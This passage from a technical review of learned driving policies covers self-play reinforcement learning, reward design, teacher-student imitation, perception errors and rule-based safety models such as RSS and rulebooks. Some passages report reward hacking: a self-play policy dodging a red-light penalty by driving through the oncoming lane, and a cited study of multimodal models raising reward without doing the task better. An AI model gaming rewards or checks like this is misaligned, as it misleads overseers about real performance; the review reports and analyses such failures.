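Gigaflow and CaRL had information that no perception system supplies perfectly, and *Pictura* (2026) observes that few on-board sensors could provide Gigaflow's inputs. Gigaflow's designers did show the policy only the 20 nearest road users in training, and they hid a random part of the map from it. Its nuPlan and Waymax scores also include scenes with missing traffic-light states and obstacles that appear at the last moment. But software had prepared those scenes from real recordings, and the policy never interpreted an image. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), cars do practise against copies of themselves from images, but the policy learns by a form of DAgger instead of directly from the reward.

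The simulated pedestrians and cyclists are also crude. *SHRED* (2026) notes that in Gigaflow they obey the same equations of motion as cars, so a pedestrian moves like a very small car and can't step sideways off a kerb as a real one can. *SHRED* gives each type of road user its own way of moving and its own reward.

Replayed traffic, as in RAD, has the same weakness as the simulator Lu and colleagues used. The recorded cars can't brake for the policy's car, so the policy can't learn how its movements affect other people. In the nuPlan table, the same recorded human path scores 13 points lower when the surrounding cars react.

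### Conventions and laws that the reward doesn't cover

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to reproduce Gigaflow's approach for use in Tartu, Estonia. They trained on a detailed map of the city with a reward modelled on Gigaflow's. Their better policy collided about as rarely as Gigaflow on the CARLA routes, but it broke so many traffic rules that it scored 29 on a set where Gigaflow scored 93.

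A red light in their simulator is a coloured line across the lane that enters the junction, and the car loses points if it touches the line. In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they inspected, the car exploited this reward by going around the line through the oncoming lane. Most of the rest were counted as violations because CARLA, unlike their simulator, penalizes a car that has crossed the line but not fully entered the junction when the light changes.

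Sisask and colleagues tested right of way in 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a give-way line. The cars never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the encounters. Hiding the lines changed the outcome in only one case.

The reward explains this well. If exactly one of the two cars gives way, both avoid the collision penalty, and the total delay is about the same whichever one waits, so the reward doesn't distinguish the legal outcome from the illegal one. Copies of one policy can settle on any convention that works between them, whereas human drivers would expect the car on the side road to wait for the one on the main road.

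The policy treated pedestrians just as haphazardly. It stopped for 39% of those waiting at a crosswalk. When a pedestrian was already crossing, it stopped in 14% of cases, passed behind the person in 71% and passed in front in 15%.

Neither of Sisask and colleagues' policies is closely comparable to Gigaflow. Their networks were a tenth the size of Gigaflow's, and the better policy trained on 57 years of driving, compared with Gigaflow's 9,500. Gigaflow rarely ran red lights, although its reward was similar. Greater scale may well remove clumsy exploits, but it's hard to see how more training could teach a policy a rule that has no effect on its return.

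Courtesy has the same problem, because letting someone merge delays the car slightly and the reward gives no credit for the other driver's convenience. Police instructions are even harder to handle, because Gigaflow's network receives other road users only as moving rectangles. An officer waving traffic through a red light would appear as a small rectangle beside a stop line that the car is penalized for crossing. A school bus with its stop arm out would look the same as any other vehicle of its size. Designers could add inputs and penalties for each such case, but Sisask and colleagues had not found a general way to calculate even whether a car had given way at a line.

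The other remedy is to bring back some of the human data that Gigaflow did without. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that reward-maximizing policies may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people, and it adds a reward for behaviour to which a model of human driving assigns high probability. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) combines self-play with a small amount of recorded driving.

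### Refining driving models that reason in language

Reinforcement learning has also become a finishing stage for vision-language-action models. These are large networks that take in camera images and text and produce a planned path, and some of them write out their reasoning first. Developers train them on examples and then often apply GRPO, a method that became well known from the language model DeepSeek-R1. For one scene, the model proposes several paths, and each receives a reward r. Training makes a path more or less likely according to

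A = (r − average r) / spread of r

where A is the path's advantage over the others. If three of four paths score 1 and the fourth hits a parked car and scores 0, the safe paths each get an advantage of +0.58 and the collision gets −1.73. If all four score 1, the reward provides no reason to prefer any of them.

*DriveStack-VLA* (2026) scores each path on avoiding collisions, keeping a margin around the car and staying on the drivable road, and penalizes output in the wrong format. Like RAD's reward, this one has no term for progress. A path on which the car never moves could satisfy all three driving terms, so the model's earlier training has to keep the car moving. The developers preserve that training with a second penalty, which grows as the model drifts from its earlier version.

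*Learning Vision-Language-Action World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) also rewards the written output. The model receives reward for putting its scene description, prediction, reasoning and final action in the right places, and for choosing the same high-level actions as the reference answer. A format check can confirm that the reasoning is present, but not that the path follows from it.

*DriveVLM-RL* uses a vision-language model to score how closely the scene matches written descriptions of safe and dangerous situations, and includes that score in the reward. These descriptions could in principle cover an officer's signal or a stopped school bus, which Gigaflow's reward terms can't, but the model would have to recognise them in the image.

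Research outside driving suggests caution about simple rewards. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models of several sizes to answer safety questions about images and found that the models could raise their reward without doing the task better. Rewards based on keywords as evidence sometimes created new shortcuts, while rewards based on checking the meaning against the image reduced them. A driving model rewarded for keywords might learn to mention a cyclist in its reasoning and then choose a path without accounting for the cyclist.

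## When the teacher sees more than the car's sensors

Gigaflow and CaRL drove with nearly exact information about the scene, which researchers call privileged information. Developers can also give this information only to a teacher, a program that drives in the simulator. A student policy learns to choose the same actions as the teacher from camera images and other sensor data. This method, called learning by cheating, can produce almost unlimited demonstrations, and the teacher never misperceives the road.

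The student sees only what the car's sensors capture. If the teacher brakes for a pedestrian hidden behind a van, the recording pairs a braking command with a view that shows no pedestrian. Even if the cameras work perfectly, training rewards the student for copying an action whose cause it can't see.

### Two hidden pedestrians in a hundred views

Suppose 100 training examples show the same street with the same parked van. In two of them a pedestrian is about to step out from behind the van, and the teacher brakes. In the other 98 nobody is there, and the teacher drives on. All 100 images look alike, so a student that always predicts the most common action matches the teacher 98% of the time and never brakes.

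Predicting an average doesn't help much. If the teacher brakes at 6 m/s², the prediction with the smallest squared error is 2% of that, or 0.12 m/s², which a passenger would barely notice. Collecting more examples doesn't change the proportions. The network might also learn to brake for some irrelevant detail that the two images happen to share, which is a form of causal confusion.

A student can instead predict a distribution over actions, assigning 2% probability to braking and 98% to driving on. This preserves the risk, but the software still has to choose an action. If it takes the most probable one, the car never brakes. If it samples from the distribution, the car brakes for only one in 50 hidden pedestrians, and 49 of every 50 times it brakes, no pedestrian is there.

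The software could also weigh the consequences. Under the simple rule from earlier, a car should brake when the probability of a collision times the collision penalty exceeds 1. At a 2% probability, the car brakes beside every such van if the penalty is above 50 and drives on if it is lower. A real car could slow down a little instead. Either way, somebody has to supply the penalty, because copying the teacher doesn't provide one.

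### How LEAD changes the teacher

In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) changed the teacher so that a student could imitate it. They started with PDM-Lite, a hand-written program that drives very well in CARLA. Better teachers had once produced better students, but by 2025 the students' performance had levelled off well below that of their teachers.

The student was TransFuser, a network that turns camera and lidar data into a path and a target speed. Nguyen and colleagues found three mismatches between it and the teacher.

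| Mismatch | What the teacher had | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Road users and traffic lights outside the student's view | The teacher ignores them. It also drives no faster than nearby traffic, since the student often can't see a speed-limit sign |
| Uncertainty | Exact speeds and accelerations, which let it leave very small margins | The teacher brakes near visible hazards, slows at night and in heavy rain, and treats oncoming vehicles as larger than they are when turning across them |
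| Intent | The complete route | The student receives the previous, current and next route points instead of one, and receives them earlier in the network |

The intent mismatch caused failures. If the next route point lay in an adjacent lane, the student steered sharply towards it and ignored the traffic. If the point was behind the car, as can happen in a roundabout, the planned path became incoherent. This happened even in clear weather with little traffic, so poor perception was an unlikely cause. In training, the teacher's path had nearly always led to the point, so heading straight for it was an easy shortcut to learn. The old network also used the point to adjust the path but not the speed, so a car that had strayed could turn hard at a speed suited to driving straight.

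The researchers made the changes in stages. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with each infraction. Routes are about 2 km long in Longest6 v2 and about 150 metres long in Bench2Drive, another CARLA test.

| Training | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Original teacher | 22.5 | 83.6 |
| Teacher with the visibility and uncertainty changes | 34.1 | 84.9 |
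| Route point supplied earlier in the network | 40.7 | 87.3 |
| Three route points | 42.1 | 89.3 |

The network and the amount of data stayed the same between the first two rows, so the demonstrations must account for the improvement. It is less clear which change to the demonstrations mattered, because Nguyen and colleagues introduced the visibility and uncertainty changes together. The new teacher is also more cautious, so the student may have gained partly from copying a more careful driver. The last change in score on Longest6 v2 is smaller than the variation between training runs.

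Correcting the shortcut also made the student leave its route more often, because it no longer snapped back towards the next point after drifting off.

The changes also don't remove the danger to the hidden pedestrian. If the teacher ignores everyone the student can't see, it drives on in all 100 views in the example, and the student learns always to do the same, which is wrong in two of them. A teacher could slow down wherever a van might conceal someone, but the main paper describes no such rule. Waymo's collision with a child in Santa Monica also raised the question of how fast a car should drive near a blind spot.

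With more data, a larger network and added radar, the student reached 95 on Bench2Drive and 62 on Longest6 v2, close to the teacher's 97 and 73. It still failed or committed an infraction on about one Bench2Drive trip in eight, compared with one in 29 for the teacher. In a town absent from its training data, on routes averaging 12 km, its distance-adjusted driving score was 4, compared with 58.5 for PDM-Lite. Nguyen and colleagues attribute much of the remaining gap to compounding errors, the usual weakness of behaviour cloning. They haven't yet shown that their changes help a real car drive.

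### How perception errors reach the planner

A planner in a modular system can have the same problem on the road, because its designers may have tested it with an accurate scene and then connected it to an imperfect perception system. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, express the car's response in a form that amounts to

response = policy(true scene + perception error)

An error matters only if it changes the car's response in a harmful way. Mistaking a van for a lorry may do no harm if the car stops in either case. But the car may hit an object it fails to detect, or brake hard on an empty road because it detects one that isn't there.

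How long an error lasts also matters. Suppose two detectors running at ten frames per second both miss a pedestrian in 10% of frames. One misses scattered single frames, and the other misses one full second in every ten. At 50 km/h, a car travels 1.4 metres during a single missed frame but 14 metres during a missed second.

Some trackers estimate an object's speed by dividing the distance between its last two measured positions by the time between them, so errors in position cause errors in speed. If the two positions measured for a stationary pedestrian are off by 10 cm in opposite directions and the frames are a tenth of a second apart, the pedestrian would appear to be moving at 2 m/s, a brisk walking pace.

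An identity switch happens when a tracker confuses two objects. When a cyclist passes a parked van, for example, the tracker might assign the van's history to the cyclist, and the prediction software would then predict that the cyclist will stay still. *Motion Prediction Performance Analysis for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) injected such switches into recorded tracks. In one comparison, prediction performance fell by 35.5% when the switch lasted for two time steps and by 59.1% when it lasted until the end of the scene. A model that also received an image of the scene was less affected than one that used tracks alone. These tests measured prediction, not driving, but tracking failures also contributed to the Uber and Cruise crashes discussed later.

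Modular systems can also lose information about uncertainty between stages. In the driving system that Schreier, Renz and colleagues built for *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023), the planner received an object only if the detector's confidence was at least 0.3 and the tracker had followed it for four consecutive frames. A possible pedestrian with a confidence of 0.29 would not reach the planner. Even if the true chance of a person being there were only 0.029, it should affect the decisions of a planner with a sound collision penalty.

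### Injecting errors into a planner

Researchers can measure these effects by feeding a planner realistic errors in a simulator. In *Testing the Safety of Self-driving Vehicles by Simulating Perception and Prediction*, Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2020) at Uber's self-driving unit trained a model on pairs of true scenes and the outputs of a real perception and prediction system, so that it could imitate those outputs in new scenes. A test engineer could sketch a scene in minutes, without simulating cameras or lidar.

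Piazzoni and colleagues used the same idea to compare sensors. They ran the perception software from Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, on a thousand recorded street scenes and compared its output with human labels. They used the differences to model how often the software missed objects, how long it missed them for, and how far off its positions were, depending on where each object was and how much of it was visible. They connected this model to the rest of Apollo in a simulator and ran each of three scenarios 500 times for every set of sensors.

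With only a front camera, the car came within a metre of a jaywalking pedestrian in 99.2% of runs. It came that close to a slower vehicle ahead in 61.6% of runs, and had a similar near-collision in 59.0% of runs with both the pedestrian and the vehicle. With lidar alone, or with camera, lidar and radar together, it never came that close in any scenario.

The driving software was the same throughout, so the perception errors caused the difference. The camera version detected the jaywalker about as often as the others did, but its position estimates were so poor that the planner didn't predict the collision. Detection rates don't measure this kind of error. However, Apollo 5.0 is old software, and results from a single front camera are weak evidence about modern systems with cameras all round.

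Small perception errors can also cause unsafe driving. *EMPERROR* (2024) trained a model to imitate the mistakes of three camera-based detectors, then searched for plausible mistakes that would mislead a planner trained by imitation, and found that even minor ones led to unsafe behaviour. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) searched for errors that barely lower a detector's score but make the car break driving rules, and found them for both an optimization-based planner and a simple lane-keeping planner. These searches show that dangerous errors exist, but they don't measure how often a car would encounter them.

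### Scoring perception by its effect on the plan

If some small errors are dangerous and many large ones are harmless, a detector's score should reflect what its errors do to the driving. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed a measure called planning KL-divergence, or PKL. They trained a planner on more than a million recorded vehicle paths to predict where a car would go over the next four seconds or so. For a detector A,

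PKL(A) = Σ D( p(x | true objects) ‖ p(x | objects reported by A) )

where p is the planner's probability that the car will be at position x, and the sum covers a series of future moments. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) × log(P(x) / Q(x))

A perfect detector scores 0, and higher scores are worse. Suppose the planner, given the true objects, assigns a 90% probability to stopping for a pedestrian at a crosswalk and 10% to continuing. If the detector misses the pedestrian and the probabilities swap, the divergence is 1.76. If it instead misses a parked car in a side street and the probabilities shift only to 88% and 12%, the divergence is 0.002.

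The detector that Philion and colleagues tested did worst on a scene where it reported a false object directly ahead, so the planner predicted that the car would stop when it should have continued. It did best on a scene where it reported several false pedestrians, which made no difference because the car was waiting at a light.

They also showed online workers pairs of artificial errors on which PKL disagreed with the nuScenes Detection Score, a standard measure that combines detection with errors in position, size, direction and speed. In 79% of 730 responses, the workers agreed with PKL about which errors were more dangerous. Some of their comments suggested they hadn't fully understood the task, and their opinions about danger don't show how the errors would affect actual driving.

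PKL also depends on the planner's objective. If the planner has learned to pass pedestrians on the pavement without slowing, failing to detect them barely affects the score, even if a better planner would have slowed down. PKL measures how much the plan changes, not how much worse it becomes, so a harmless change, such as swerving left instead of right around a box, can raise the score. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) warns that such scores are comparable only when they come from the same planner.

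Schreier and colleagues tested whether planner-based measures predict how well a car drives. They trained 16 versions of lidar detectors, connected each to the same learned planner in CARLA, and compared the detectors' scores with how well the car drove. Their planner-based measures, which didn't include PKL, were the distance between the path planned from true objects and the path planned from detected ones, either averaged along the path or taken at its end. A correlation of 1 would mean that a measure matched driving performance perfectly.

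| Measure | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes Detection Score | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Average precision | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Change in planned path, average | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Change in planned path, end point | 0.70 | 0.65 |

Weighting average precision towards nearby objects raised its correlation with collisions to 0.955. But 16 detectors are too few to rank the measures confidently. The 95% interval around the top figure of 0.85 runs from roughly 0.62 to 0.95, which includes every other number in its column. The result is also compatible with the attacks on planners, because detectors with better average performance can tend to produce better driving overall even if a rare error that hardly affects a detector's score can still cause a crash.

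### What UniAD passes to its planner

Joint training is meant to solve the problem by letting the planner influence what perception passes on. *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced UniAD, a network whose tracking, mapping, prediction and planning stages exchange lists of numbers called queries instead of finished boxes, so context that a box leaves out can reach the planner. The network first trains on perception alone and then on all the tasks together.

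Hu and colleagues compared UniAD with a network that had a separate output for each task, all reading the same image features. Tracking accuracy was almost identical, at 0.358 for UniAD and 0.356 for the other network. But UniAD's planned paths collided with recorded road users in 0.43% of cases, compared with 0.94% for the other network. Since tracking was hardly better, the gain probably came from how the stages shared information. A version that planned directly, without learning the other tasks, collided in 0.77% of cases.

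In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, the planned path stayed reasonable even though the tracker had missed some objects or got their direction badly wrong. Joint training is meant to achieve this, but it would make a crash harder to investigate. The car could steer around an object that was missing from the log, so the omission would not prove that the planner lacked the information. The planner might also have ignored an object that was tracked correctly. To find out what information the planner used, an investigator would have to alter the network's internal numbers and see whether the plan changed.

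UniAD is also only partly learned. After the network proposes a path, a hand-written cost function moves it away from space the network expects to be occupied. This step cut the collision rate at three seconds ahead from 1.39% to 1.05%, but moved the paths slightly farther from those of the human drivers. If the network wrongly predicts that an occupied space will be empty, this step won't move the path away from it.

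All these figures come from open-loop tests, which compare planned paths with recordings without letting the policy drive. UniAD keeps more information about the scene, but when Nguyen and colleagues let a version of it drive the long CARLA routes, it completed an average of 1.4% of each, even though its training data included that town.

### Bad weather, damaged images and camera-only driving

Adding sensors makes the car less likely to miss something. Nguyen and colleagues trained their student with different sensors but kept the same small image network and cameras covering all directions.

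| Sensors | Longest6 v2 score | Bench2Drive score | Bench2Drive trips completed without infractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras only | 43 | 91.6 | 79.5% |
| Cameras and lidar | 52 | 94.7 | 85.6% |
| Cameras and radar | 52 | 94.2 | 85.3% |
| All three | 54 | 95.0 | 84.3% |

Adding lidar or radar cut unsuccessful trips from about 20% to 15%, and adding both helped little more. How the student learned mattered at least as much. The previous TransFuser had lidar but scored 23 and 83.5, lower than the new camera-only version, although the older model's cameras also covered a narrower view. The sensors were simulated, so the results can't show whether a camera-only car is safe in real fog or glare, which is the subject of a federal investigation into Tesla.

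A second sensor helps less when the same weather impairs both. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 1% of pedestrians in clear air and 20% in fog, and 5% of driving is in fog. Each misses about 2% overall, so if their errors were independent, both would miss the same pedestrian 0.04% of the time. The true figure is 0.21%, more than five times higher, and nearly all of those misses happen in fog.

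*WZPlanner* (2026) tested driving through roadworks in CARLA, running 76 scenarios on a clear day, at a foggy dusk and on a stormy night. A model with cameras and lidar had the highest driving score in both comparisons, but SimLingo, which Nguyen and colleagues list as camera-only, completed the most routes successfully. The two measures can favor different systems because the driving score gives partial credit for an unfinished route and the success rate gives none.

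*RoboDriveVLM* (2025) found that vision-language models predicted paths more robustly than other models under most kinds of sensor corruption, but still not robustly enough. It also found that corrupted text instructions misled them.

Another approach is to let the network adjust itself during the drive. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) added heavy random noise to the sensor input of five driving models and updated them as they drove. All five got higher driving scores with the updates than without. But the test used only ten routes, and where a model had several possible settings, the paper reports the one that scored best. In separate tests on recorded scenes, adaptation made some planned paths worse.

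A policy can also allow for poor sensing by slowing down, as the LEAD teacher does at night and in heavy rain. If a car reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s², its stopping distance in metres is

0.5 × v + v² / 12

where v is its speed in metres per second. A car that can detect an obstacle 60 metres away can stop in time from 86 km/h. If fog halves that range to 30 metres, the highest safe speed falls to 58 km/h. A student trained only by imitation will learn to slow down this much only if its teacher did.

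## Writing the objective as ordered rules and safe distances

Designers can write a limit, such as a safe speed in fog, directly into the software instead of relying on a student policy to copy it from its teacher. Two well-known proposals apply this idea to driving as a whole. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) defines the distances a car must keep and what it must do when it gets too close. A rulebook ranks the car's duties by importance. People write most of the rules in both, but designers can also use the rules to restrict or train a learned policy.

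### Five rules and a definition of blame

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology, proposed RSS in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They started from the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. They turned it into five rules:

- Don't run into the vehicle ahead.
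- Don't cut in recklessly.
- Don't insist on right of way when another driver fails to give it.
- Take care where something blocks the view.
- Avoid any collision that you can avoid without causing another.

RSS defines a "proper response" to each dangerous situation, and a road user who fails to make it is responsible for the resulting collision. For example, a driver who has a green light but hits a car stuck in the junction is responsible if there was room to brake. RSS doesn't guarantee that a car will never be in a collision, because a car with traffic on all sides can't stop its neighbours from hitting it, and the only sure way to avoid being surrounded is to stay parked.

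Sometimes neither party to a collision is to blame. Suppose a car follows another at a proper distance, and the car in front swerves at the last moment to avoid a stopped vehicle. The following car may be unable to stop before hitting that vehicle. Its driver was entitled to assume that the car in front was also keeping a safe distance. The driver in front broke that rule but wasn't in the crash.

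### The following-distance formula

For two cars travelling in the same direction, the minimum safe gap is

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

Here vᵣ is the rear car's speed and v_f is the front car's speed. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond, and during that time it may accelerate at up to a. It then brakes at b or harder, while the front car brakes no harder than B. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

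Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s², b is 4 m/s² and B is 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.25 metres before it responds and 55.1 metres while braking from 21 m/s. The front car needs 25 metres to stop. The gap must therefore be at least 40.4 metres, or about two seconds at 20 m/s.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Required gap |
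|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| Rear car can brake at 6 m/s² | 22.0 m |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| Response takes 1 second | 56.5 m |
| Front car may stop instantly | 65.4 m |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a high value of B covers more emergencies but leads to very defensive driving, and that the rear car can't determine how hard the front car can brake. They argue that regulators should set different values for robots and people, and for dry, wet and icy roads.

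### Why no collision follows if everyone complies

The proof for a single lane is an induction over time. It assumes that the cars start with a safe gap, as defined by the formula, and never reverse. The gap must become too short before the cars can touch, and at that moment the rear car has to begin its proper response. It has ρ seconds to react and must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped.

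The formula leaves enough room for this response even if the front car brakes at B throughout, so the cars don't touch before the gap becomes safe or the rear car stops. A stopped car may not move off until the gap is safe, so in either case the next stretch of driving begins from a safe gap and the same argument applies.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the argument to several lanes by defining a safe sideways distance. A situation is dangerous only when two cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways. The car works out its response to each neighbour separately and follows the strictest limit. The responses can be combined this way because RSS never requires a car to speed up for a tailgater, which could conflict with braking for the car in front. With further definitions for junctions, pedestrians and blocked views, they prove that no collisions occur if all road users comply.

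*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a machine-checked proof of the lengthwise case in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. Such a proof can't show that the assumed braking limits hold on a real street.

Choosing the limits is also a social question. RSS permits assertive driving but forbids aggressive driving, and *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that the boundary between them depends on what a particular society accepts. The same is true of the limit RSS lets a car assume on how fast a pedestrian will emerge from behind a parked vehicle. Without that limit, the car would have to crawl past every parked vehicle. The limit chosen for children near a school would partly determine whether the Waymo that hit a child in Santa Monica had responded properly under RSS.

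### What RSS assumes about perception

The collision proof assumes that the car perceives the road correctly. Suppose the front car in the example is travelling at 18 m/s, but the rear car's perception system reports 20. The required gap is 45.1 metres, but the software calculates 40.4, which removes about 4.7 metres of margin. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s² at the shorter gap and the rear car responds exactly as the rules allow, the rear car hits the stationary front car at about 6 m/s, or 22 km/h.

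A mistaken assumption about braking has almost the same effect. If the front car's speed is correct but it can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the rear car's following distance is 5 metres too short. An investigator would need the logged speed estimate to tell which error occurred. A rear car in the first case could still avoid the collision by braking at 4.4 m/s² instead of 4, so the error matters only when several worst cases coincide.

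Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect ordinary measurement errors to be harmless, because a comfortable ride keeps the car well away from the minimum distances. They worry more about misses, where the system treats a dangerous situation as safe, and ghosts, where it treats a safe one as dangerous.

They also show that a small position error can have a large effect. A car travelling at 30 m/s towards a stopped vehicle 150 metres ahead must brake at 3 m/s² straight away if the vehicle is in its lane, but needn't brake hard if the vehicle is on the roadside. An error of 5 metres, less than 3.5% of the distance, is enough to confuse the two cases, so they propose measuring sideways position relative to the lane.

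For dangerous mistakes, they set a target of one per billion hours of driving. Testing for this directly would take more than a billion hours, so they propose three separately built perception systems that vote on whether a situation is dangerous. If each makes each kind of mistake with probability at most p per hour, the chance that the vote is wrong is at most

6 × c × p²

where c is 1 if the systems' errors are independent and larger if they tend to fail together. With p at one in 100,000 and c at 1, the limit is 0.6 mistakes per billion hours, and each system would need only about 100,000 hours of testing.

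The factor c is assumed rather than measured. In the earlier fog example, a camera and a lidar missed the same pedestrian more than five times as often as independent sensors would. A c of 5.5 raises the limit to 3.3 mistakes per billion hours, above the target. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that fog makes cameras miss objects but makes lidar report objects that aren't there, and that a car in thick fog would already be driving slowly.

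### Rulebooks and what they do with unranked rules

RSS covers safe distances but not comfort, progress or most traffic law. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), by Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at nuTonomy, proposes a way to combine all of these. nuTonomy was a self-driving company owned by the car-parts maker Aptiv.

A rule in a rulebook is a function that measures how badly a possible outcome breaks the rule, with 0 meaning full compliance. A speed-limit rule might count the seconds spent above the limit, and a rule against harming people might measure the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies. When the car can't fully obey a rule, it can still minimize the violation.

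Designers then rank the rules, but they can leave some pairs unranked. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if this condition holds:

for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), some higher-ranked rule r′ has r′(x) < r′(y)

In other words, x may break a rule more badly than y only if it does better on a more important one. Enough progress can make up for a collision in the weighted sums that most driving rewards use, but not in a rulebook that ranks avoiding collisions first. Weights can still combine rules of equal rank.

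Suppose a car comes up behind a slow cyclist in a lane bordered by a solid line, with no oncoming traffic. The rulebook specifies 1.5 metres of clearance.

| Path | Blocked by cyclist | Clearance shortfall | Time over the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | Yes | 0 m | 0 s |
| Squeeze past in the lane | No | 0.9 m | 0 s |
| Cross the line | No | 0 m | 3 s |

If avoiding being blocked is the top rule, and leaving the cyclist enough clearance ranks above staying inside the line, the car crosses the line to pass. If staying inside the line ranks above clearance instead, the car squeezes past without crossing. If both of those rules rank above avoiding being blocked, the car stays behind the cyclist, however long that takes.

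If the rules on clearance and the line both rank below the rule against being blocked, but neither ranks above the other, staying behind is still the worst choice. Each of the other two paths does better on one of the two lower rules, so they can't be ranked against each other and the planning software may pick either. Censi and colleagues consider this useful because a regulator can fix the priorities that matter and leave the rest to manufacturers. In this case, though, the software could choose to pass a cyclist at a distance of 60 cm.

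A perception error can make any of these rankings ineffective. If the car estimates that the cyclist is one metre farther to the side than they really are, squeezing past appears to leave 1.6 metres of clearance. That path then seems to break no rule, so the car chooses it under every ranking.

A disadvantage of strict ranking is that, if the clearance rule ranks above the rule against crossing the centre line, the car would spend another 30 seconds on the wrong side of the road to gain one more centimetre of clearance, as long as it still had less than 1.5 metres. Designers have to choose the thresholds carefully to prevent this, much as they would have to tune weights.

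### When avoiding blame means a harder crash

Censi and colleagues tested the planner of nuTonomy's research car in a case where it couldn't avoid a collision. They gave it false input in which two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, moving slowly towards the car, one of them in its lane. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needed 12.9 metres to stop.

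When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down. When avoiding collisions that were the car's own fault ranked above avoiding those caused by others, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle travelling the wrong way. Censi and colleagues say this ranking fully captures the idea behind RSS. The ranking protects people who did nothing wrong, but here it also led to a faster impact than swerving did.

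They thought such priorities should come from public debate rather than from engineers, and that only putting human safety first was beyond dispute. nuTonomy's production software had about 15 rules. They estimated that covering all the rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals.

### From proposals to a standard

IEEE 2846-2022, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, is the closest thing to an agreed version of the RSS assumptions. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) describes it as a minimum set of assumptions about what other road users might reasonably do in common scenarios, based on how they move. Developers can choose their own safety model, but it has to take these assumptions into account.

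The standard largely leaves developers to choose the numbers, though Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had wanted regulation to set them. A companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, describes how to find and check suitable values for each scenario (IEEE, 2024). IEEE warns that following it doesn't guarantee the safety of the whole system. An amendment to the original standard followed in 2025.

### Turning traffic law into something a computer can check

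Traffic law is harder to formalise than a following distance. Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) collected 19 driving objectives for *ScenicRules*, a benchmark that tests driving software against ranked rules. They wrote most of them in a logic that can express conditions over time, such as "the whole car stays on the correct side of the road throughout". Each rule also has a score for how badly the car broke it. Since 19 rules can have more than 10³⁵ possible orders, they ranked seven groups of rules instead.

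In a dataset where people compared possible paths in 92 driving scenes, the rulebook's ranking agreed with the majority preference 80.9% of the time. The typical individual rater agreed with the majority about 84% of the time, so the rulebook came fairly close to the limit set by human disagreement. A machine-learning model trained on the ratings did about as well, at 82.3%.

Agreement rose to about 86% when each scene had its own ranking, although these rankings appear to have been fitted to the same ratings used to score them. In one scene, several pedestrians walked close to the car. The standard ranking favoured a lane change to gain clearance, but most people wanted the car to hold its course, apparently because the pedestrians had caused the problem. This preference gives some support to RSS's emphasis on responsibility.

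Small changes in wording also affected the results. When Chang and colleagues required only the centre of the car to be on the correct side of the road, 69 preferences changed and agreement fell by two percentage points.

They then searched for situations in which two simple driving programs broke the rules. One followed a given path using hand-written control, and the other was a policy trained with PPO, the algorithm used in Gigaflow and CaRL. Severity in the table ranges from 0 (the run broke no rules) to 1 (it broke all of them), with higher-ranked rules weighted more heavily.

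| Scenes | Hand-written: runs with a violation | Learned: runs with a violation | Hand-written: average severity | Learned: average severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, vehicles only | 76.6% | 96.9% | 0.127 | 0.134 |
| Ordinary, with pedestrians or cyclists | 86.4% | 97.7% | 0.124 | 0.161 |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0.470 | 0.252 |
| Near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | 98.0% | 92.7% | 0.265 | 0.105 |

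The learned policy did worse in ordinary scenes but much better in near-accidents. The violation rates look alarming mainly because the search was designed to find failures and even one minor violation counted. The severity figures are more informative and show why a simple count of broken rules can mislead.

### Training and filtering learned policies with rules

Rules can also serve as a training signal. In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) formalised parts of the UK Highway Code on safe speed, following distance and giving way to pedestrians and cyclists. They first trained a vision-language-action model to copy expert driving in CARLA. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for obeying the rules and penalise it for departing from the expert's actions.

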